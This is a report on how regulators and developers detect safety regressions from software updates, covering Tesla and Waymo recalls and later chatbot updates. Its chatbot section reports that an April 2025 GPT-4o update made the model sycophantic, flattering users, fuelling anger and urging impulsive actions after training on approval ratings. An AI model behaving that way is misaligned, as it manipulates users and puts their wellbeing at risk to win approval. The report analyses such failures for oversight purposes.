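An investigation normally starts with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which NHTSA collects complaints and sends the manufacturer formal requests for data. If the problem looks serious enough, the agency upgrades the case to an *engineering analysis*, with more detailed testing and crash analysis. The manufacturer may agree to a recall at any point, and NHTSA can order one if the manufacturer refuses. If there are later signs that the remedy did not work, the agency opens a *recall query*.

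NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within 120 days and an engineering analysis within a year, according to Motor1. Recent Tesla cases have taken much longer. In October 2024, after reports of four crashes, NHTSA began to evaluate how well Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility. It didn't upgrade the case to an engineering analysis until March 2026. That analysis will also examine Tesla's changes to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly, according to NHTSA (2026), so the system has been changing during the investigation.

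The sudden-braking case took more than four years and shows why an investigation may never establish whether a particular change made cars less safe. In mid-2021, Tesla switched these cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Complaints to NHTSA began to rise that November. They reached 99 by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened its evaluation of what owners called "phantom braking".

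According to NHTSA, some patterns in Tesla's data matched the switch to cameras. But the complaints also rose and fell with publicity, including a Tesla recall in October 2021, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates meant to reduce the braking. The agency counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

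The switch is a plausible cause, but the closing document doesn't give the rate of false braking per mile before and after it. Without that rate, an outsider can't separate the effect of losing the radar from the effect of the news. The later decline in complaints is also ambiguous, since the updates may have worked or owners may simply have stopped complaining. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without needing to resolve this, because it had found no collisions and considered the hazard low. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

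### What auditors found

The US transport department's inspector general has repeatedly criticised NHTSA's defect work. The inspector general published audits of the agency's defects office in 2002, 2004 and 2011, and another in June 2015 that the transport secretary had requested after General Motors' ignition-switch recalls. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reports that the 2015 audit found weaknesses in data analysis, staffing and training. The staff who screened complaints had no detailed guidance on how to weigh the evidence. According to National Law Review, the panel that chose cases did not record why it had rejected some, and nobody systematically followed the issues that the agency had decided to monitor.

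DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) describes some of the same problems and makes twelve recommendations. Auditors examined 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 missed their deadlines. In all eight 2021 investigations they sampled, NHTSA's defect investigation office had not followed its procedures for evaluating risk, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes*. The Independent reports that the office had no integrated computer system for its investigations. The auditors credited the office with modernising its data systems and reorganising its staff.

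These auditors did not estimate how many defects went unnoticed, and a missed deadline does not mean that the agency missed a defect. But the delays matter more for software than for ignition switches because software changes so often. If each version lasts six weeks, even a preliminary evaluation that finishes on time will last almost as long as three versions. The evidence on whether the office has improved is getting old. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audit reports for the six months to March 2026, none of them on NHTSA.

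### When an update is legally a recall

Under US law, a recall is a formal admission that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a safety standard, together with a free remedy. A recall does not require the car to go back to a garage. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, whether the remedy is a new part or an over-the-air software update.

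NHTSA applied this rule to Tesla in October 2021, while investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In September, Tesla had sent out an update that helped Autopilot recognise flashing emergency lights at night, without filing a recall. In a letter quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA asked why and said that any manufacturer must file a recall notice if its over-the-air update "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety".

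The wording is ambiguous, so a company can describe an update as an improvement to a system that was already safe enough. The company makes that judgement first. If it is wrong, NHTSA can challenge it, but only after learning about the update and the danger. Treating every improvement as a recall, however, would give developers a reason to delay useful changes and make serious notices harder to spot among trivial ones.

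NHTSA accepts some fixes without a recall. Tesla's Smart Summon lets owners use a phone to move an empty car through a car park. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars. In two of the crashes, snow had covered the cameras and the software had not detected it. Tesla released its first two fixes nine days after the investigation opened, and four more over the following ten months. The agency closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, and its summary mentions no recall.

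This summary is unusually useful for studying updates because it dates all six, explains what each one was for, and measures exposure by the number of times people used the feature. But it gives only "millions" of sessions and "a fraction of 1%" with an incident, which is too vague to compare the software before and after any of the updates. The recall database doesn't list these six updates or the two that Tesla released for sudden braking, so any count of software recalls leaves out repairs like these.

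### The Tesla release of October 2021

Less than two weeks after NHTSA's letter, Tesla released a version that it had to withdraw within hours. The company called it version 10.3 of the Full Self-Driving beta, and the firmware was number 2021.36.5.2. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the whole sequence:

- **Saturday 23 October, late:** Tesla releases the update to drivers in its early-access programme. The recall covers 11,704 cars.
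- **Sunday morning:** Owners begin to report false collision warnings and automatic braking with nothing to brake for. Within hours, Tesla cancels the update on cars that haven't installed it. On the others, it returns the software to an earlier version, switches off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or does both.
- **Sunday evening:** Engineers reproduce the fault reliably, find its cause and write a correction, which they test overnight.
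- **Monday morning:** Tesla begins sending out the corrected version and turns the safety features back on.
- **Tuesday:** Tesla decides to file a recall. By the time it files on Friday, all but 17 of the cars have the correction.

The fault began when a parked car came out of a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The new software could then break the connection between the chips, making the neural networks that process video run less regularly than they should. This disrupted the car's estimates of how other vehicles were moving. The car sometimes calculated a negative speed for a nearby vehicle, and the emergency braking system reacted as if a collision were coming. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

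People could find this fault without calculating a crash rate. Suppose it affected each car about once every 100 days. With 11,704 cars, about 117 drivers would experience it on the first day. If it affected each car once every 100,000 days, the fleet would have one case every eight or nine days, and the driver might well dismiss it as a one-off.

The fault was also easy to recognise. The car sounded a chime and displayed a warning as it braked, the trouble started the morning after an update, and the drivers had volunteered to try new software, so they were likely to report problems. Once engineers could reproduce the fault, they no longer needed statistics to connect it to the release. In the longer investigation into sudden braking, a similar symptom had built up over months across hundreds of thousands of cars, and NHTSA never published a firm cause.

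The early-access programme served as a canary release, though without a random sample or a control group, and it kept the fault to a small part of Tesla's fleet. But the emergency response left some cars without automatic emergency braking until they received the correction. Withdrawing a feature to stop false alarms also stops its real interventions. That was probably a good trade-off for a day or so, but it might not be over months.

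Unsafe behavior can last much longer when the designers intended it. In October 2020, Tesla gave early-access drivers a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass some stop signs without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records that the company decided to recall the function in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. That was 15 months after the release, compared with three days for the false braking. Tests of whether software behaves as specified would have passed the rolling stop, and drivers who liked it had no reason to complain.

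### The Autopilot recall and its remedy

A remedy meant to change how people drive is much harder to check than a return to an earlier version, which should bring back the old behaviour. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The recall came out of the same investigation as the 2021 letter. By then, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part.

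Tesla sent out a remedy with several parts, including changes to Autopilot's controls. NHTSA opened a recall query four and a half months after the recall. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives three main reasons: crashes in cars that already had the remedy, the results of the agency's early tests, and Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

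The agency counted 20 such crashes. Without mileage figures, that count can't show whether the remedy worked. The remedy halved the danger if the same cars would have had 40 crashes without it, but the danger doubled if they would have had ten. The crashes do show that the remedy had not eliminated the problem, which may be reason enough for a regulator to investigate again.

NHTSA's tests are more informative because they compared the old software directly with the new. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency found no difference in when the warnings began if the camera that watches the driver was covered. This is good evidence that one part of the system had not improved in one important condition. The tests did not measure how often drivers cover the camera, or whether the other changes made drivers more attentive.

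Tesla also released updates outside the recall that appeared to address the same concerns, and the agency wants to know why the recall did not include them. These updates make the remedy harder to evaluate. If crashes fell in early 2024, an analyst would have trouble telling whether the recall, a later update or a change in drivers' habits caused the drop.

By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A physical recall would rarely reach such a high share. But NHTSA's query is about whether the installed software works, which the installation rate doesn't measure. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after NHTSA opened the query, there appears to be no public document closing or upgrading it.

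### Recall records as evidence

A good recall filing can explain how a fault occurs, list the affected versions and give a dated chronology, none of which crash statistics provide. An engineer at another company could use the October 2021 filing to check whether that company's cars handle a sleeping chip correctly. Developers could also add the same sequence of events to their pre-release tests.

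The filing also shows how poorly the recall form suits software. The form has fields for the production dates and identification numbers of the affected vehicles. Tesla listed cars built between 2017 and 2021, but it identified the affected ones from its records of who had installed the release. The field for the faulty component's name is blank in one version of the filing and contains the software release in another, so a researcher who searched that field for software faults would find only the second version.

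Tesla also estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. This means they all had the faulty software, not that they all braked for no reason. The filing does not include how many did, how far the cars drove or how often the old version gave false warnings. Readers can therefore tell that the release introduced a dangerous fault, but not how much it raised the risk.

Manufacturers write the chronologies and choose what to include. Tesla's chronology for the October 2021 release describes events almost hour by hour. Its chronology for the rolling stop goes straight from the release in October 2020 to the first meeting with NHTSA in January 2022, so it doesn't show when anyone at Tesla first had doubts about the function.

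Recalls also cover only regressions that somebody has found. If an update raised injury crashes by 20% through many slightly worse decisions, there might be no single fault to describe in a filing. NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's school-bus fix in November 2026, but other remedies may have failed without NHTSA noticing, so the number of queries is a poor estimate of how often remedies fail.

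Recall counts are also a poor way to rank companies. The recall of the October 2021 release, which had no known crashes, counts the same as the Autopilot recall, which followed an investigation that linked misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. A company with thorough logs and a cautious legal department will file more recalls than a company that looks less closely, even if its cars are safer. Ranking companies by recalls would also reward them for describing repairs as improvements.

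### What other rules require of updates

The main international rule is UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021 and is mandatory for new cars in the European Union. The United States does not take part in the vehicle approval system that the regulation belongs to. A manufacturer must satisfy an approval authority that it can manage updates safely to get a certificate, which lasts up to three years. It must then record each update's purpose, the vehicles it is meant for, the systems it affects and the tests it passed. If an update affects whether the vehicle still meets the approved standard, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

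Regulation 156 also provides for a software identification number, called an RXSWIN, which inspectors can read from the car. It links the software in an approved system, such as the steering, to the approval for that system. The number only partly solves the problem of deciding what counts as a version, because it has to change only when an update affects the approval, so several smaller releases can share one number. An authority can inspect the manufacturer's records of versions and target vehicles, but the regulation does not require the manufacturer to send the authority the miles driven on each version or a daily account of the rollout.

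In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a separate global regulation on automated driving that includes monitoring and reporting after vehicles enter service. The UN's earlier guidelines call for prompt reports of serious events and periodic summaries of others, given as rates per hour of operation or per kilometre. These summaries would give regulators the exposure data that US crash reports lack. But the guidelines group the data by type of vehicle, so the average could fail to reveal a bad release unless the authority asked for data on each version separately.

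China exercises more control before an update goes out. Its national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, resembles the UN regulation and has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice requiring carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities and to get approval first for some changes, including those to automated driving functions. The notice also bars companies from using updates to hide defects. Regulators should therefore know which update a company plans to send and to which models. But a filing made before release can't include the miles driven or crashes that occur afterward, so detecting a regression still depends on accident reports and defect investigations.

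In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a duty to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform and to publish its findings. Ministers can require companies to supply information for this purpose. The Act leaves details such as software versions, mileage and rollout dates to regulations. The government announced in 2025 that the full system would start in the second half of 2027, with small passenger services allowed earlier under a separate permit scheme. Britain could therefore still require companies to report mileage for each software version from the outset, which would be much easier than adding the requirement to an established system.

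California regulates robotaxis through permits. A company needs approval to widen the area or conditions in which its cars operate, but it can normally change the driving software within those limits without a new permit. The Public Utilities Commission's quarterly mileage figures give the state good exposure data by American standards. In April 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed collecting its own mileage data from commercial services, along with reports of hard braking and of cars that become stuck.

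Since July 2026, a state law has also let California police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours. Each notice gives the date of the violation, so the department could compare violations with software release dates if it asked the company for those dates. The number of notices will also depend on where officers are and how willing they are to write them.

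## A documented case: Waymo's August 2025 release and school buses

Waymo traced one regression to a single release and explained how it happened in recall report 25E084, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. The recall covers the fifth-generation driving software on 3,067 cars, from the release dated 20 August 2025 up to the one dated 5 November, which fixed the fault. A year later, it is still unclear how much the August release raised the risk and how well the fix worked, because Waymo has not published how many stopped school buses its cars encountered on each version.

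### How the fault worked

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop.

Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. The August release kept this goal but changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopping or stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

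According to Waymo, the cars had not behaved this way before the August release. The fault came from a new prediction method feeding an older rule, much like Bhattacharjee and Shi's example of a pedestrian classifier that disturbs the planning software. Testing the two parts separately could easily have missed it. Engineers would probably have had to run the whole system in front of a stopped bus until the car began to treat itself as an obstruction.

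### From release to recall

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in the rate of such events, find the cause and write a correction |
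| 17 October | NHTSA opens preliminary evaluation PE25013 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send the correction as a hotfix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to file a recall |

Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault. About nine weeks passed between broad deployment and the last car getting the hotfix.

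Every car had received the hotfix two weeks before the Safety Board met, so the recall itself changed nothing on the road. But it created a public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office had already asked Waymo by email whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

### Who noticed

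Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating an increase in the rate of one kind of event. Crash counts would not have revealed the fault, since there were no crashes. Field monitoring had detected the event of 22 September, but Waymo linked it to the fault only later.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. This may be the first event in Waymo's chronology, although Waymo describes the car in that event as slowing to 5 mph, not as stopping.

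Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that officials understood what the cars were doing only after the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage.

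The district had been ticketing Waymo for these violations. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo paid each ticket on time and so knew about the violations. The company can reasonably be said to have known, but whoever paid the tickets may not have told its safety engineers. Pickford also said that Waymo issued its update after meeting district officials in November. Waymo says it had already decided on the hotfix on 30 October.

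Waymo's chronology gives no exact day for the October analysis, so readers can't tell whether its own monitoring, the tickets or NHTSA's questions prompted it. This matters to developers considering similar monitoring, because if the tickets prompted the analysis, the fault might have lasted much longer in cities without cameras on their buses. NHTSA later asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident.

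The failure was probably rare per encounter, which would help explain how the release passed Waymo's checks. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week in autumn 2025, they met about 14,000 between the first and last of the 12 citations, or roughly 1,200 per citation. The true failure rate must have been higher, because at least one event drew no citation and many buses may have had no camera. But at one failure per 1,200 encounters, cars in a canary release to 5% of the fleet would have met only about 400 buses in four weeks and had a 70% chance of no failures.

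### Why the counts can't show how much the risk rose

Austin's classes began on 19 August, one day before the release date. Robotaxis meet few school buses in summer, and Waymo's service was growing, so the number of illegal passes would have risen that autumn even if the software had not changed.

Dividing the number of events by miles driven would correct for the growth, but only dividing by the number of stopped school buses encountered would also correct for the start of school. Waymo reported "increased rates of events" without giving the unit, so it is unclear whether the rise its engineers analysed was partly seasonal.

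Austin's count also begins before the release was in wide use. The district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that they began in the first week of school, about a month before Waymo deployed the release broadly. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 violations.

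Some cars may have had the new software in late August, since "broadly deployed" suggests that Waymo started with a smaller group. According to Blad, Atlanta schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, and any that happened before 20 August must have had a cause other than the new software. The old software therefore seems to have occasionally passed stopped buses too, and the August release made the problem worse by adding a new way to fail. Waymo's report does not give how often this happened before the release.

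The evidence that the release introduced a dangerous fault is still strong, because engineers traced a wrong decision to a particular change in the software. This evidence does not depend on the counts, and neither the start of school nor the growth of the service could have caused that decision. These confounders do make it hard to tell how large the increase was.

Waymo has also compared its cars with human drivers. Its Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, and its safety chief said the cars performed better than people around buses. NewsNation reported that Austin's cameras produced more than 6,700 citations to all drivers from August 2025, so Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the total. That is a better record than other drivers' only if Waymo's cars made up more than about 0.3% of the traffic that meets Austin's buses. Even then,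 the comparison wouldn't show whether the update made the cars less safe, because the previous version may have been safer still.

### Incidents during the rollout

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November, the day the hotfix began to reach cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, says Waymo gave assurances that updates were "in place". The lawyers counted five violations after 5 November and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". They demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

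But all five violations had happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the hotfix. If it updated cars at a steady pace, about a quarter of them had the new software by 8 November and three-quarters by 14 November. Over those days, updated cars would have done nearly 40% of the driving. About two of the five violations would therefore have involved updated cars if the hotfix had no effect, and none if it worked perfectly. The dates fit both possibilities, and Waymo may have updated Austin earlier or later than other cities.

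Waymo includes a citation from 14 November among the 12 related to the fault. This suggests that the car still had the old software, but the recall report does not give the car's software version. NHTSA asked for the version at the time of each incident, in enough detail to identify individual updates. An analyst without that information should exclude 5 to 17 November from both the before and after periods, even though this discards five of Austin's 19 violations.

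The district's demand was still reasonable. Children were at risk whichever version the cars were running, and Waymo had told the district the problem was solved when many cars had not yet received the correction.

### After the hotfix

On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo passed an Austin school bus that was loading students. The bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a letter quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Every car should have had the new software by that date.

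Waymo announced the recall four days later. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". Waymo would not suspend service during school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed.

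By mid-January, Austin's count had reached 24. That was five more violations in about five and a half school weeks, excluding Thanksgiving and the winter break, or 0.9 a week, compared with 1.5 a week up to 14 November. If the hotfix had made no difference, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. The cars were still passing school buses illegally, but there were too few violations to show whether they were doing it less often.

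At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, began an investigation in January 2026 (HWY26FH007). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

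Completely fixing the August fault would not have prevented the 12 January incident, because the car stopped correctly and a remote assistance worker then gave it the wrong answer. Anyone judging the hotfix should therefore exclude the incident, but it should be included when judging the safety of Waymo's service around school buses, since remote assistance is part of that service.

### Recall query RQ26006

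On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the filing. "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency treats the total as confidential and publicly lists only eight citations from Austin. News reports, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), give 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, which are also lower than the schools' own later counts.

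Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". If it did receive none, that is good evidence that the cars had improved by the spring. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query, and at January's rate the district would have recorded about 18 violations in those weeks. Even at a rate of one violation a month, the chance of recording none would be about 1%.

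This assumes that the district's cameras and ticketing worked as before. It also doesn't show that the November hotfix was responsible. Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise them, and may have released several updates by March. It may also have changed how remote assistants work.

### The missing denominator

NHTSA's "majority" does not by itself show that the hotfix failed, because the period after the hotfix was much longer than the period before it. About nine school weeks passed between broad deployment and the end of the hotfix rollout, and about 35 more passed before NHTSA opened the query.

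Suppose the cars met the same number of stopped buses every week and had one incident a week before the hotfix. If the hotfix halved the rate, there would be 9 incidents before it and 17.5 after it, so 66% would come after it. If the hotfix had no effect, 80% would come after it. The hotfix would have to cut the rate by more than 74% for most of the incidents to come before it.

The result depends heavily on how long NHTSA kept counting incidents and how much the fleet's exposure grew. The table shows the share of incidents that would occur after the hotfix under three assumptions.

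| Period after the hotfix | No effect | Rate halved | Rate cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 school weeks, constant exposure | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| 35 school weeks, double the weekly exposure | 89% | 80% | 61% |
| 15 school weeks, constant exposure | 63% | 45% | 25% |

Waymo's whole fleet grew. The company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*). By late November, a recall of all its driverless vehicles covered 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But RQ26006 covers slightly fewer vehicles than the original recall did, so the total mileage of the cars in question probably didn't double unless each car drove far more.

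The last row matters because of Waymo's reply. There were about 15 school weeks between the end of the rollout and the end of March. If incidents stopped when the citations did, all the incidents after the hotfix happened in these 15 weeks. They could be a majority only if the average rate in those weeks was more than 60% of the earlier rate. The hotfix and any later updates would then have cut the rate by less than 40% on average before the spring, and the good record since March would mean that a later change produced most of the reduction.

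That conclusion also has weak points. Cars may have kept passing buses after March without getting tickets. NHTSA may have found more incidents in the later period because it was looking harder. It may also have counted incidents from before mid-September, which would make the earlier period longer than nine weeks and a majority of incidents in the later period more damaging to Waymo's case. Even if exposure were constant and the counts complete, it would take about 60 incidents to distinguish a hotfix that halved the rate from one that did nothing, and NHTSA has not published how many it has.

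### Data that would settle it

Waymo could answer most of these questions by publishing a record of every encounter with a stopped school bus, beginning well before August 2025. Each entry would need the date, the city, the software version, whether the car passed illegally and whether a remote assistant took part. Waymo would also need to use the same automatic check throughout to find illegal passes, so that increased attention after the Atlanta video could not affect the numbers.

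Anyone could then calculate the rate of illegal passes per encounter before the August release, under that release, and after the hotfix. Analysts would still have to adjust for changes in where the cars drove.

NHTSA requested much of this information in its letter of 3 December 2025, including the date, place and software version of each incident and any contact with remote assistants. However, it asked only for the total number of stopped buses each car had encountered. A car that had encountered 50 buses might have encountered 10 or 40 of them on the old software, so the totals would not be enough to calculate an incident rate for either version. The agency could request a breakdown by software version in RQ26006.

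Waymo could also replay recorded encounters through the version before August, the August release and the hotfix. Replay is better suited to this fault than to most, because the bus is standing still and the first question is whether the car stays stopped. Replay could also reveal any failures that the hotfix introduced.

The logs should also contain the reason for each illegal pass. If no illegal pass after the hotfix resulted from the software classifying the car as blocking the bus, the hotfix repaired the fault named in the recall. NHTSA could still require a further remedy if the cars kept passing buses illegally for other reasons.

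## Updates to chatbots and other hosted models

A hosted language model has far more exposure than any fleet of cars. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's chief executive of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. The developer can also give a new version to a random sample of users without waiting for anyone to install it. But harm from a chatbot is much harder to count than harm from cars. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medication, they may fall ill weeks later, and the developer will probably never find out.

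Developers therefore count bad answers, which they can do quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A test on 1% of 800 million users, with a control group of the same size, would include about 12,000 such people in each group every week. Suppose the old version answers 600 of them badly and the new one 720, a rise of 20%. The two groups would then produce 1,320 bad answers in a week, and about 750 are enough to detect a 20% rise. Waymo would need 2.4 years to detect the same rise in injury crashes. But someone first has to decide which answers were bad, and counting them is only a substitute for measuring harm, as counting hard braking is for measuring crashes.

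### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be a safety problem, because it might affect people's mental health or make them too dependent on the chatbot. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

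The update had passed several kinds of review. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions that tested its maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred side by side, and how they used the product.

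None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. The offline results "generally looked good", and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

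OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, the model learns to give answers that score well on such signals, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

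The A/B test also used those ratings, so it was a poor way to detect this fault. A model that has learned to win approval will probably get higher ratings in a trial, whether or not its advice is good.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, while Waymo's school-bus fault was on the road for about nine weeks. Flattery was easy to notice because so many users encountered it. Users would have been much slower to notice an update that made the model give dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000.

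OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with users who volunteered to give feedback.

OpenAI never published the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the April update, so outsiders can't calculate a rate ratio. For a later release, however, its *GPT-5 System Card*, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed test fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The fixed test therefore gave a good idea of what users would experience, at least for this release.

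### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave worse answers to some users in August and early September 2025. This case is more about quality than safety, and Anthropic reported no injuries or dangerous advice. But a safety regression could spread through the same servers, and the same tests could miss it.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the systems that run the models. The models themselves had not changed, so the faults would not have appeared in a log of model versions.

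| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Word selection | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4–12 September | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

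The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

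Anthropic uses benchmarks, safety evaluations and small canary groups, but these didn't pick up the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still get the right final answer on a test. Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations.

An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose 2% of answers from the correct servers are bad, and 20% of those from the wrong servers are. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall share of bad answers rises only from 2% to 2.14%. Detecting that rise takes about 120,000 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly takes only about 35 graded answers from each, but engineers would first have to suspect the servers.

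User reports were similarly confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, while many users noticed nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two faults, both resolved, and the full report eight days later described three.

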